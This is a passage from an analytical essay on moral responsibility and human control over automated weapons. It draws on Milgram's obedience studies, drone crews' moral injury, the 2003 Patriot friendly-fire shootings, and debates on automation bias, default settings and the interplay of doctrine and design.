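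Radar does not detect the people aboard an aircraft, so a warship's crew sees an abstract picture even when nobody has edited the people out. If abstract images do weaken an operator's sense of responsibility, the ordinary track display should do so too.

### Milgram's near and distant victims

Cummings's main experimental support comes from Milgram's studies at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The victim was in on the experiment and the shocks were fake. According to Cummings, 70% of volunteers refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was in a remote place.

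The second figure is correct. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reports that 26 volunteers went all the way and 14 broke off. But the 70% comes from a different condition, as a later reanalysis makes clear. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked Milgram's handwritten summary sheets and combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers. Four of these versions varied how close the victim was:

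| Position of the victim | Volunteers who stopped before the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, without crying out | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| In another room, crying out | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| In the same room | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| In the same room, with the volunteer holding the victim's hand to the shock plate | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Seeing the victim therefore raised refusals from 35% to 60%, and the 70% figure is for volunteers who also had to touch him. The corrected effect is smaller than the one Cummings reports but still large. The word "refused" can also overstate the volunteers' resistance, because it covers anyone who stopped before 450 volts, however many weaker shocks they had already given.

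The crying out made almost no difference, which suggests that adding a little human content to a display may not be enough to make operators stop.

Another version of Milgram's experiment is closer to Cummings's idea than the versions that varied distance. The volunteer read out the test words while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. People evidently find it easier to take part in harm when another person performs the final act. A machine that performs the final act might have the same effect, though Milgram did not test this.

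In Milgram's experiments, orders mattered at least as much as distance. When the volunteers chose the shock level themselves, only 1 of 40 went to the maximum. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, 9 of 40 did. Haslam and colleagues conclude that the volunteer's relations to the authority and to the victim affected obedience roughly equally. Cummings's account relies on both effects, because it treats the display as a barrier between operator and victim and the software as an authority. But Milgram's authority was a man who insisted that the volunteer continue, and a recommendation on a console may influence an operator much less.

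Many of Milgram's volunteers suspected that the shocks weren't real, and recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script. The results make a moral buffer plausible, but designers can't use them to estimate how much it would affect a trained officer.

### Grossman's rule of distance

Cummings also reproduces a chart by Grossman that shows resistance to killing falling with distance, from hand-to-hand fighting through the knife, pistol and rifle to the bomber. Grossman reports virtually no refusals to fire from far away and a significant number at close quarters.

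The chart is based on the assumption that people have a strong natural resistance to killing. For this, Grossman relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed after the Second World War that only 15 to 25% of infantrymen had fired their weapons in action. Historians who later examined Marshall's surviving field notebooks found none of the tallies he would have needed to calculate this figure, and none of his assistants could remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Milgram's results are also inconsistent with an overwhelming resistance, since 12 of 40 volunteers gave the maximum shock while holding the victim's hand to the plate.

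In *Not so remote drone warfare*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) disputes the rule that killing gets easier with distance. In Rwanda, killers carried out a genocide largely with machetes. At Haditha in Iraq in 2005, US Marines shot 24 unarmed civilians, including small children, from close range. These cases show that seeing a victim's face does not reliably prevent killing. Distance could still matter, because hatred or rage may overcome a resistance that would otherwise have held. Grossman himself accepted that people standing face to face can be emotionally distant.

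Jeangène Vilmer's other, stronger objection is that Grossman's chart measures distance in metres, but a drone crew thousands of kilometres away may see a target far better than a pilot flying overhead. An American officer said the distance that matters was the 18 inches between his eyes and the screen. A French Mirage pilot described the people beneath his aircraft as little black dots and said he never saw blood, whereas a drone crew keeps watching after the strike to count the dead.

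### Crews who watch the people they kill

A crew may follow a person for days, weeks or even months before striking him. Crew members have described watching targets play with their dogs and do laundry. One American told an interviewer that, a few days after killing a man, he started thinking about the man's child growing up without a father, and that after about two weeks he broke down and sought help.

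In 2010 Philip Alston, then the United Nations investigator for unlawful killings, warned that remote crews might develop a "Playstation" mentality. Jeangène Vilmer replies that no evidence supports this, and quotes a crew member who hated the comparison because "Nobody gets hurt in video games." But Royakkers and van Est quote a young drone pilot who said that the work was like a video game and could make him a little bloodthirsty. These accounts show that both reactions exist, but not how common either is. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, warns against two stereotypes, the traumatised hero and the "gung-ho joystick warrior".

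Otto and Webber examined medical records and found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in their rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. Other researchers have found more symptoms among drone crews. These findings are good evidence against the idea that remote killing leaves the killer unharmed. They are weaker evidence that crews feel responsible, because long shifts and daily moves between war and family life could also make people ill.

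*Moral injury* is a better test, because a person who feels guilty about a killing is treating it as at least partly their own act. The term covers the guilt, shame and loss of trust that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their own moral beliefs. Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* treats drone operators as moral agents whom killing can injure. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021) describes a study of diaries kept by 43 US Air Force personnel in drone operations. The study found the work "infused" with moral emotions. The researchers had not asked anyone to keep a diary, so the entries were not written for them, although people who keep diaries may be more reflective than their colleagues. Rauch and Ansari's *Drone Pilots*, which also draws on diaries, calls the relation between crew and target "distanciated intimacy".

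All of this counts against Grossman's rule, but it supports much of what Cummings says about displays. The crews who suffer are looking at detailed video of people. One French image operator said, "When it is too difficult, we zoom out to protect ourselves", which amounts to using a display control as a moral buffer. French crews also found some strikes easier to watch after their drones began carrying bombs in 2019, because the blast and smoke filled the picture. Before then, they had watched helicopters fire bullets and saw more of what happened to the victims.

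Tine Molendijk, who studies moral injury among soldiers, told Radboud University that a small-drone pilot wearing video goggles can follow a target until the two are practically side by side, and then see the killing up close. In a typical firefight in Afghanistan, soldiers saw flashes in the mountains but not the people they were killing. Soldiers on the battlefield may therefore feel more distant from the killing than drone pilots do.

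A drone operator sees a man with his children, while an Aegis officer in a combat information centre sees a symbol with a speed and a height. The distress of drone crews is therefore no evidence that a track display leaves an officer's feelings intact. If the picture matters as much as it seems to, the officer should be among those most emotionally distanced from the killing.

Cummings also worries that sharing a task can dilute responsibility, and suggests designing systems so that as few people as possible take part in each decision. American drone teams often divide the pilot, sensor operator and intelligence staff between several sites. The French instead put four people in one cockpit and encourage them to disagree, because they believe that people in separate places care only about their own part. Cummings's advice and the French practice are compatible if separation weakens responsibility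 and the number of people does not, but French officers' satisfaction with their own arrangement is not a controlled comparison.

### Feeling bound to what the machine does

Drone crews still choose the target and fire. Cummings's account might better fit a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, since its operator really could say that the machine had done it. But in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, argues that people who work closely with autonomous weapons may instead become morally "enmeshed" with them and suffer moral injury over killings they did not choose.

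Part of the argument comes from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool act together as a "collective". Alexander draws a comparison with a Marine firing a rifle. The Marine cannot control the bullet once he has fired, and someone may step into its path, yet he still feels responsible for the death. This comparison is clearly weak because the Marine chose when to fire and at whom. Alexander's comparison with a commander is better, since a commander cannot control what each Marine does on patrol but may still feel responsible if one of them commits a war crime.

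Alexander also draws on the experience of bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers gave their robots names and genders, and sometimes held something like a funeral when one was destroyed. They asked repairers to fix a damaged robot's parts instead of replacing them, and on rare occasions they risked their lives to protect a robot. This is evidence that soldiers became attached to machines that save lives, but grieving for a robot is different from feeling guilty about what a robot has done.

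The last part of the argument concerns *moral luck*, the puzzle that we judge people partly on things outside their control. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame him, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander expects the operator of an autonomous weapon to feel much like the driver. Nobody has tested this, and Alexander notes that the only data come from drone crews.

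Cummings and Alexander both start from the human habit of treating machines like people, but reach opposite conclusions. Which is right may depend on the role people give the machine. An officer who sees the software as an expert or a superior can pass the blame upwards, whereas one who sees it as a subordinate may feel answerable for it, as a commander does for a Marine. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, makes a related distinction between systems that extend a person's will and systems that replace it, and argues that people who use a system to extend their will can retain both control and responsibility.

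Neither feeling reliably shows who is responsible, so a display that made every operator feel as guilty as possible would be no more accurate than the cartoon dog. Alexander also cites the ethicist Jai Galliott, who suggests that operators may suffer moral injury because a system gives them too little power to ensure that a killing is just.

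## The view that some choices put to operators are not real choices

Galliott worries that an officer may understand the screen perfectly and feel the full weight of a killing, yet have no power to act on either. This can happen when the officer is forced to choose without a chance to wait or check. Critics argue that such a decision is not a real choice.

The usual vocabulary makes this fault easy to miss. Officials say a human is "in the loop" if a machine needs a person's authorisation to fire, and "on the loop" if a person supervises and can intervene. DiNapoli (2026) observes in *The End of the Loop* that the first phrase suggests direct human involvement and appears even in US policy on nuclear weapons. But Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person placed at the end of the process may be "ornamental", reassuring everyone without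 affecting the outcome.

### Four forms of forced choice

With a *veto window*, the system fires unless the operator objects in time. Silence counts as approval whether the operator agrees with the machine, is still reading the screen or has not noticed the prompt.

A *yes-or-no prompt* does nothing until the operator responds, but it accepts only approval or rejection. An officer who thinks a track is probably hostile but wants to call a neighbouring unit before deciding has no button for that. If rejecting the target means losing it for good, the officer may approve the strike just to avoid losing it.

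A *narrowed menu* lets the operator choose freely, but only among items the machine has selected. The US Army's ATLAS program, which is meant to speed up targeting from ground vehicles, presents the crew with a list of "objects of interest". The crew can't pick something the software left out, and may not know it left anything out.

An *all-or-none switch* offers only full automation or very little. An officer who wants the machine's speed against missiles and a person's caution about aircraft can't have both.

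The American Patriot air-defence system had the all-or-none switch, and in 2003 its crews also had very little time to decide. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its crew can run it in semi-automatic mode (management by consent) or automatic mode (management by exception). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He describes the automatic mode as mostly all or none, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

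According to Hawley, engineers took the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a very high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Patriot seemed to have done well against Iraqi Scud missiles. A former congressional investigator later told CBS News, in *The Patriot Flawed?*, that the evidence supported only two to four interceptions out of 44.

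For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders assigned the Patriot to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. It killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). The Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), says that a symbol on the battery crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

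The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for this label were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado coming in to land met the criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft were also using another IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

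The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the two men. Nothing in the board's account suggests that the console prevented the crew from waiting a little longer. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

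After this, Hawley reports, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The Patriot then could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders time for a second look. In effect, the units had created a middle setting that the designers had not provided.

The improvisation failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

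The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account in stating that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. It says that two batteries and the centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that each report made the others more confident. Hawley studied the inquiry's documents for the Army, but wrote that account fourteen years later as a "mostly personal story". The two versions may describe the same order, since Hawley grants that "ready" was in effect an order to engage. If Hawley is right about what the director intended, the director chose only to prepare, and the system fired without anyone having decided to.

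### How long the crews had

The ten-second veto window that Cummings reports comes from a briefing by the Army command that ran the batteries. Her article misdates the shootings to 2004 instead of 2003. The British board put the time available in the Tornado case at about one minute. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, gives the officer 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch and identify the target, so ten seconds may be the low end of a range.

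It is also uncertain whether the crew that shot down the Tornado had a veto. Bertuccelli notes that people believed the system was in automatic mode for the shootings, but according to the British summary, the crew "launched the missile", which sounds more like they consented to the launch. The Tornado case is therefore poor evidence about veto windows, though it is good evidence of a rushed decision. The F/A-18 case is better evidence against the all-or-none switch, because the fatal order made sense only if the system had a state between holding fire and shooting.

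### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the war. The system was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust it. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in thirty days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also blamed the encrypted IFF, which had performed "very poorly" in many exercises before the war, and weak links between air-defence systems.

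Army investigators were harsher about training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report on the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, quotes their criticism of "rote drills" and their finding that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

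A better set of options would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF or removed the interference. But the findings on design and training are closely connected, because operators are unlikely to use a veto if they have never practised spotting false alarms, and even trained operators may not have time to use one.

### What a default decides

This invented example shows why the choice between consent and veto matters. Suppose a system labels 100 tracks as missiles, but only 95 are missiles and the other 5 are friendly aircraft. The crew has time to check 20 tracks, picks them at random, and identifies each one correctly.

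On average, the 20 checked tracks will include 19 missiles and 1 friendly aircraft, and the crew decides correctly on each of them under either arrangement. The 80 tracks that nobody checks will include about 76 missiles and 4 friendly aircraft. If the system fires by default, it fires at all 80 and hits about 4 friendly aircraft. If it waits for consent, it spares those 4 but leaves about 76 missiles unengaged.

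Now reverse the proportions, so that only 5 of the 100 tracks are missiles:

| What the 100 tracks are | Default | Friendly aircraft hit | Missiles left unengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 missiles, 5 friendly aircraft | Fire unless vetoed | about 4 | 0 |
| 95 missiles, 5 friendly aircraft | Hold unless approved | 0 | about 76 |
| 5 missiles, 95 friendly aircraft | Fire unless vetoed | about 76 | 0 |
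| 5 missiles, 95 friendly aircraft | Hold unless approved | 0 | about 4 |

The default alone determines what happens to tracks that nobody checks, so whoever sets it makes a moral decision about all of them in advance. The designer makes that decision if the default is built in, but shares it with the commander if the commander can switch the default.

Which default is better also depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the share of labelled tracks that really are missiles, *M* the harm done by an unengaged missile and *F* the harm of hitting a friendly aircraft. Firing by default does less harm if

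*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If 5 of 100 tracks are missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft, engaging unchecked tracks by default is better than holding fire only if failing to engage a missile is more than 19 times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft. More time for checking reduces the harm under either default but does not change which default is better.

Bertuccelli supposes that a missile that is not engaged could kill thousands of people and a mistaken shot fewer than ten. If so, firing by default would be justified even in the reversed case. But many missiles hit nothing of importance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, Iraq fired at least 23 missiles in 2003 and Patriots engaged only nine. The Defense Science Board reports that no Iraqi ballistic missile caused the coalition any damage or deaths. Commanders could not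 have known this beforehand, and they feared chemical warheads.

The proportion *p* is also easy to get wrong. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that any aircraft over Iraq was "almost by definition" American or British. That is a good reason to distrust an "enemy aircraft" label, but the crews were looking at "missile" labels. By Hawley's count, American units fired at eleven targets, nine of which were ballistic missiles, so by this measure the label was right 82% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because crews also saw false missile tracks that they did not fire at.

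All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, though, and the only target that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A single case can't establish an error rate, but the British board had independent reasons to think the anti-radiation label was too broad. A designer could reasonably have made the system fire by default on ballistic missiles and hold fire by default on anti-radiation missiles.

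After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, reversed the default and forbade their crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask, so this decision removed the Patriot from combat. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came and the new rule did no harm, but it could have been as deadly as the old one.

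### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen to a person in such a position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

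The tactical director who ordered the launchers to "ready" nearly fits this description. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended that he receive a general officer's reprimand because he could have stopped the engagement after launch and did not. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. US Central Command announced in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, and the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the crews responsible.

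The British inquiry did not place all the blame on the crew that fired on the Tornado either. It listed the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and airspace planning among the contributory factors, and noted that the crew had complied with their rules. Hawley's 2007 report likewise traces the operators' failings to earlier decisions by software engineers, trainers and commanders. These cases show that investigators can look beyond the operator, even if some start there.

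A bad design does not excuse everything an operator does. Hawley leaves open whether the director never knew the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. If the information was in front of him and he had time to read it, some blame would be fair. If he had to remember every battery's setting while a missile seemed to be approaching, the designer was relying on his memory for safety. Elish's idea is most useful for asking what information the person had and what they could actually have done with it.

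### Machine tempo

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the problem extends beyond any particular console. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* argues that systems built for speed gradually remove the conditions for moral agency. Following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Schwarz holds that moral agency requires people to see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely outcome, and reach the decision by a process that is their own.

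Speed threatens each of these conditions. People make routine decisions by quick, automatic reasoning, which tends to ignore doubt and missing evidence. Slower deliberation can correct these oversights only if there is time, and people are less likely to deliberate when the system is faster. Operators also need time to build a mental model of how the machine behaves, and frequent software updates can make that model obsolete. Schwarz adds that a machine that predicts and recommends creates a sense of urgency by presenting the next step as something to act on now.

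Schwarz takes the central warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that if a machine works faster than we can follow, we may not know until too late when to turn it off. Leins similarly argues in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* that supervisors will almost certainly be unable to pause, reflect and stop a system once it is active. Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can retain morally meaningful control over such weapons, but still values meaningful human control as a legal requirement because it preserves some minimum of human involvement.

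The argument conflates two sources of haste. In Iraq, crews had to detect and engage some short-range missiles within roughly 90 seconds because the missiles flew so fast, and no choice of software would have slowed them. But when a program helps an army find enemy vehicles or buildings sooner, the army can decide how to use the time it has saved. Critics of target approval in Gaza and Iran object to this second kind of haste.

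A fast machine could, in principle, even give people longer to think. If a crew has 60 seconds and spends 40 of them finding and identifying a track by hand, it has 20 left for the decision. Software that does the same work in 5 seconds leaves 55. Schwarz would probably reply that armies do not buy such systems to give their officers more time. The stated aim of ATLAS is to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand. The reply is sound about how armies use the technology, but it implies that commanders and their priorities make human control nominal, using the machine to do so.

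### Options narrowed before anyone looks

Extra time helps little if the operator sees only what the machine has selected. In *Losing the Loop*, written for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as systems move from assembling data to ranking options, they begin to frame the decision before anyone deliberates. Operators then work among "machine-curated options". Annett and Giordano also think the old delays in staff work were useful because they forced people to reflect. They propose auditable records of decisions and compulsory human checkpoints when the stakes rise.

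The paper states that early military uses of software that shortlists options have already narrowed commanders' choices, but it gives no case or measurement. The mechanism is plausible, but how often it changes a commander's decision is unknown. Finding out would require comparing commanders who see the machine's shortlist with others who see the full set of options.

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* goes further, arguing that people who lose control over which choices they see lose control over reasoning itself. That claim is too strong, because commanders have always worked from options their staff prepared, and a general who picks one of three plans can still have good reasons for picking it. But Schwarz identifies a real difference between staff and software. An officer usually knows something of a colleague's background, preferences and biases and can allow for them, but may have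 no comparable knowledge of the software.

A general who is given three plans can also ask the staff for a fourth. A shortlist produced by software becomes a forced choice when the officer can't ask for other options, or can't see what the software excluded and why. A list of ten buildings to strike is better designed if it includes "none of these", even if the officer seldom chooses it.

The Stanford article's better point is that human oversight may be illusory if people rely on exactly the same inputs as the machine. This can happen even when several people are involved. In the F/A-18 shooting, two batteries and a command centre seemed to confirm one another, and each agreement made them more confident in the same mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the opposite problem, since it was cut off from units that might have contradicted what was on its screen. In both cases, the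 crews needed a different source of evidence more than a longer list of options.

### When firing by default may be the only protection

It may be impossible to give operators a real choice during a large missile attack. Hawley criticises the Patriot's automatic mode at length, but still holds that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a *saturation attack*, in which an enemy fires more missiles than people can handle one at a time. Operators who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. Hawley warns against trusting the machine too little as well as too much.

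Such attacks still happen. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East, reported that Iran fired seven ballistic missiles towards Kuwait and Bahrain on 5 June 2026 and that, according to initial assessments, defenders intercepted six. A crew may be able to approve each shot against seven missiles, but not against seventy arriving together. Requiring consent for every interceptor would then protect the operator's moral agency by putting the people under the missiles, who also have no choice, at greater risk.

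This defence is convincing, and it doesn't require anyone to give up judgement. A commander who orders automatic fire for the next ten minutes, knowing that an attack is under way and roughly how often the system mislabels aircraft, has made a real decision about a class of targets. In the formula, *p* and *M* are both high, so holding fire would be the more reckless default.

The same reasoning justifies much less for most of the thirty days in Iraq, when nine missile engagements were scattered among tens of thousands of friendly flights. But a crew may not know which situation it is in. If it has 90 seconds to detect and engage a missile, it will lose some of them by keeping the system in semi-automatic mode until a warning comes. If it leaves the system in automatic mode all night, it must rely on the label whenever a friendly aircraft returns.

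## The view that training and orders matter more than the design

Some researchers think most of the fault lies in training and orders, and that no display or default is wrong in itself. Engineers supply the modes, but officers choose between them, decide how long crews train and write the rules for firing. A Patriot battery, for example, stays in automatic mode all night because somebody orders it to.

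Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that critics often blame decision support software for human error. They make an exception for procedures that tell operators to follow the software without thinking, but blame those on the senior officers who wrote them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, similarly argue that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. A rule to fire automatically at anything fast and low might be sensible in the open ocean during a missile attack but reckless beside an airport.

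A civilian case shows the appeal of this view. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because its faulty accounting software reported missing money. But people decided to prosecute, and managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the computer was wrong.

### Why a more accurate machine may not help

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin doubt that making a machine more reliable will solve the problem of operators trusting it too much. They cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people who have rarely noticed a machine make a mistake stop checking for mistakes.

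More bias need not mean more mistakes overall, since an accurate machine also gives wrong advice less often. Suppose a program labels 1,000 tracks, and the crew checks less carefully as the program improves. The figures are invented:

| Accuracy of the program | Wrong labels | Share the crew catches | Wrong labels that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 95% | 50 | 10% | 45 |
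| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

If *e* is the program's error rate and *c* the share of errors the crew catches, the rate of uncaught errors is *e* × (1 − *c*). Going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves *e*, so uncaught errors increase only if the share the crew misses more than doubles, as it does here. At 99% the program makes so few errors that the crew's inattention no longer cancels the gain. A more accurate program can therefore still be worth having, but its designers can't assume that the crew will keep catching the same share of its errors.

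Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin infer that automation bias is mainly a matter of human factors and training. That goes further than the evidence, because designers can change more than the software's accuracy. A display could also show the software's confidence level, or which cue produced a label.

Experience does not reliably cure the problem either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Those pilots may have learned from thousands of uneventful hours that the automation could be left alone. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults in nine countries and found something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If soldiers show the same pattern, a short course on AI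 could leave them more trusting than no course at all. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin found that West Point cadets, who get much more than a short course, followed wrong advice less often than comparable civilians.

### The same automation in two services

The main evidence that organisations matter comes from the comparison that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita made between the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The two systems automate nearly the same steps, but the services ran them differently:

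| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | By hand or automatically | By hand or automatically |
| Choosing targets for the crew to engage | Semi-automatic mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Firing unless a person halts it | Automatic mode | Auto-Special doctrine |
| Preferred way of working | Automatic by default, in guidance of 2002 | Decisions by people |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may fail |

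The Army's reason for its default, given in its guidance, was that the crew has very little time to decide once the system classifies a target as a ballistic missile. The Navy instead assigned several qualified officers and sailors to identify a track, who could do so by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. Their training was "a never-ending process", according to a 1991 Navy training manual.

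Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also report that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. If so, the system required the operator's consent, as critics of the veto window would want, and the operator gave it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

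The comparison shows that a given level of automation doesn't dictate how people will use it, but not that the Navy's way is safer. The Navy has had disasters too, including Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and the Gettysburg shootdown in 2024, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the first as a failure of an approach that favoured people over automation. They give no accident rates for the two services, and a fair rate would have to account for how many aircraft each system watched and how much danger it faced. In 2003 the Patriots faced ballistic missiles while many friendly jets flew overhead, a situation cruisers aren't usually in.

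The comparison also plays down a difference in design. An Aegis crew can switch on automatic identification, automatic IFF queries and the removal of false tracks separately. A captain can also choose different degrees of autonomy for different threats, as Davidovic (2022) explains in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*. The Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, was mostly all or nothing. The Navy's more careful orders therefore relied on software that could carry them out, so Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita may be crediting doctrine with results that were partly due to the Navy's engineers.

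### Judgement before the battle

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues that people can exercise good judgement when they set Aegis doctrines before a patrol, and need not exercise it at the moment of firing.

Davidovic compares two cases. In the first, an operator targets a person because he is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. In the second, the operator draws a box on a map and instructs a defence system to engage anyone in it who meets the same description. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two if the evidence is equally good. On this view, whether a person should also confirm each target depends on whether confirmation makes the system work better.

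This argument depends heavily on the phrase "equally good". A rule can use only the features that somebody thought of in advance. If the man drops his launcher and raises his hands, a person watching will see that he is surrendering, but the system will detect this only if the rule covers surrender and the sensors can pick it up. The argument is stronger when the target is a missile, because there is no surrender to detect.

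Wood argues that a commander can control a weapon that nobody supervises. He compares the weapon to a thermostat, which keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose without further adjustment by the owner. He calls such a machine *will-extending* because it carries out what a person has decided. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine executes them. He thinks meaningful human control depends on the policy loop.

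Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its user can still control it under these conditions:

- **Competence.** The user knows the weapon's limits, including the trouble with bulldozers, well enough to foresee roughly what it will do.
- **Limits of area and time.** The user keeps it away from farms and building sites, or sends it at night when the farmers have gone home, and sets it to switch itself off.
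- **Target parameters.** The user chooses a description that suits the sensors, and can require several sensors to agree or supply a list of markings that the weapon must not strike.
- **No learning in the field.** The weapon does not change its own behaviour after launch.

Wood also assumes that the user is trying to obey the law. If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, he holds that the user controlled it and is accountable for the result. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from is in a similar position, since he can't be sure who else is inside.

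On this account, a drone that nobody can recall may be under better human control than a program that only recommends targets and waits for approval, which reverses the usual ranking of weapons. Wood regards decision support as the typical *will-offloading* system, because the recommendation comes first and influences all the thinking that follows. A person who simply defers to it has stopped making moral choices, even if that person approves every strike. Wood grants that design and training both affect how far this happens. That concession is awkward for anyone who thinks design is secondary, because the order in which a screen presents the advice and the evidence is a design choice.

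Wood's idea of control also requires little. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. Proving that a commander had control in this sense therefore does not prove that the commander used any judgement. The important part of Wood's view is its conditions, which are demanding. He accepts that precautions must increase as the gap between the decision and the strike widens.

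The people who put the Patriot into automatic mode in 2003 probably failed the test of competence, because they did not know that a Tornado coming in to land would match the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. They were hardly to blame for not knowing this.

### What training cannot supply

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that testers had already discovered the Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the software or covered the problem in operators' training. Either remedy might have saved the Tornado's crew. But a software fix would have protected every battery that installed it, whereas training works only if each new crew receives it and remembers it when needed.

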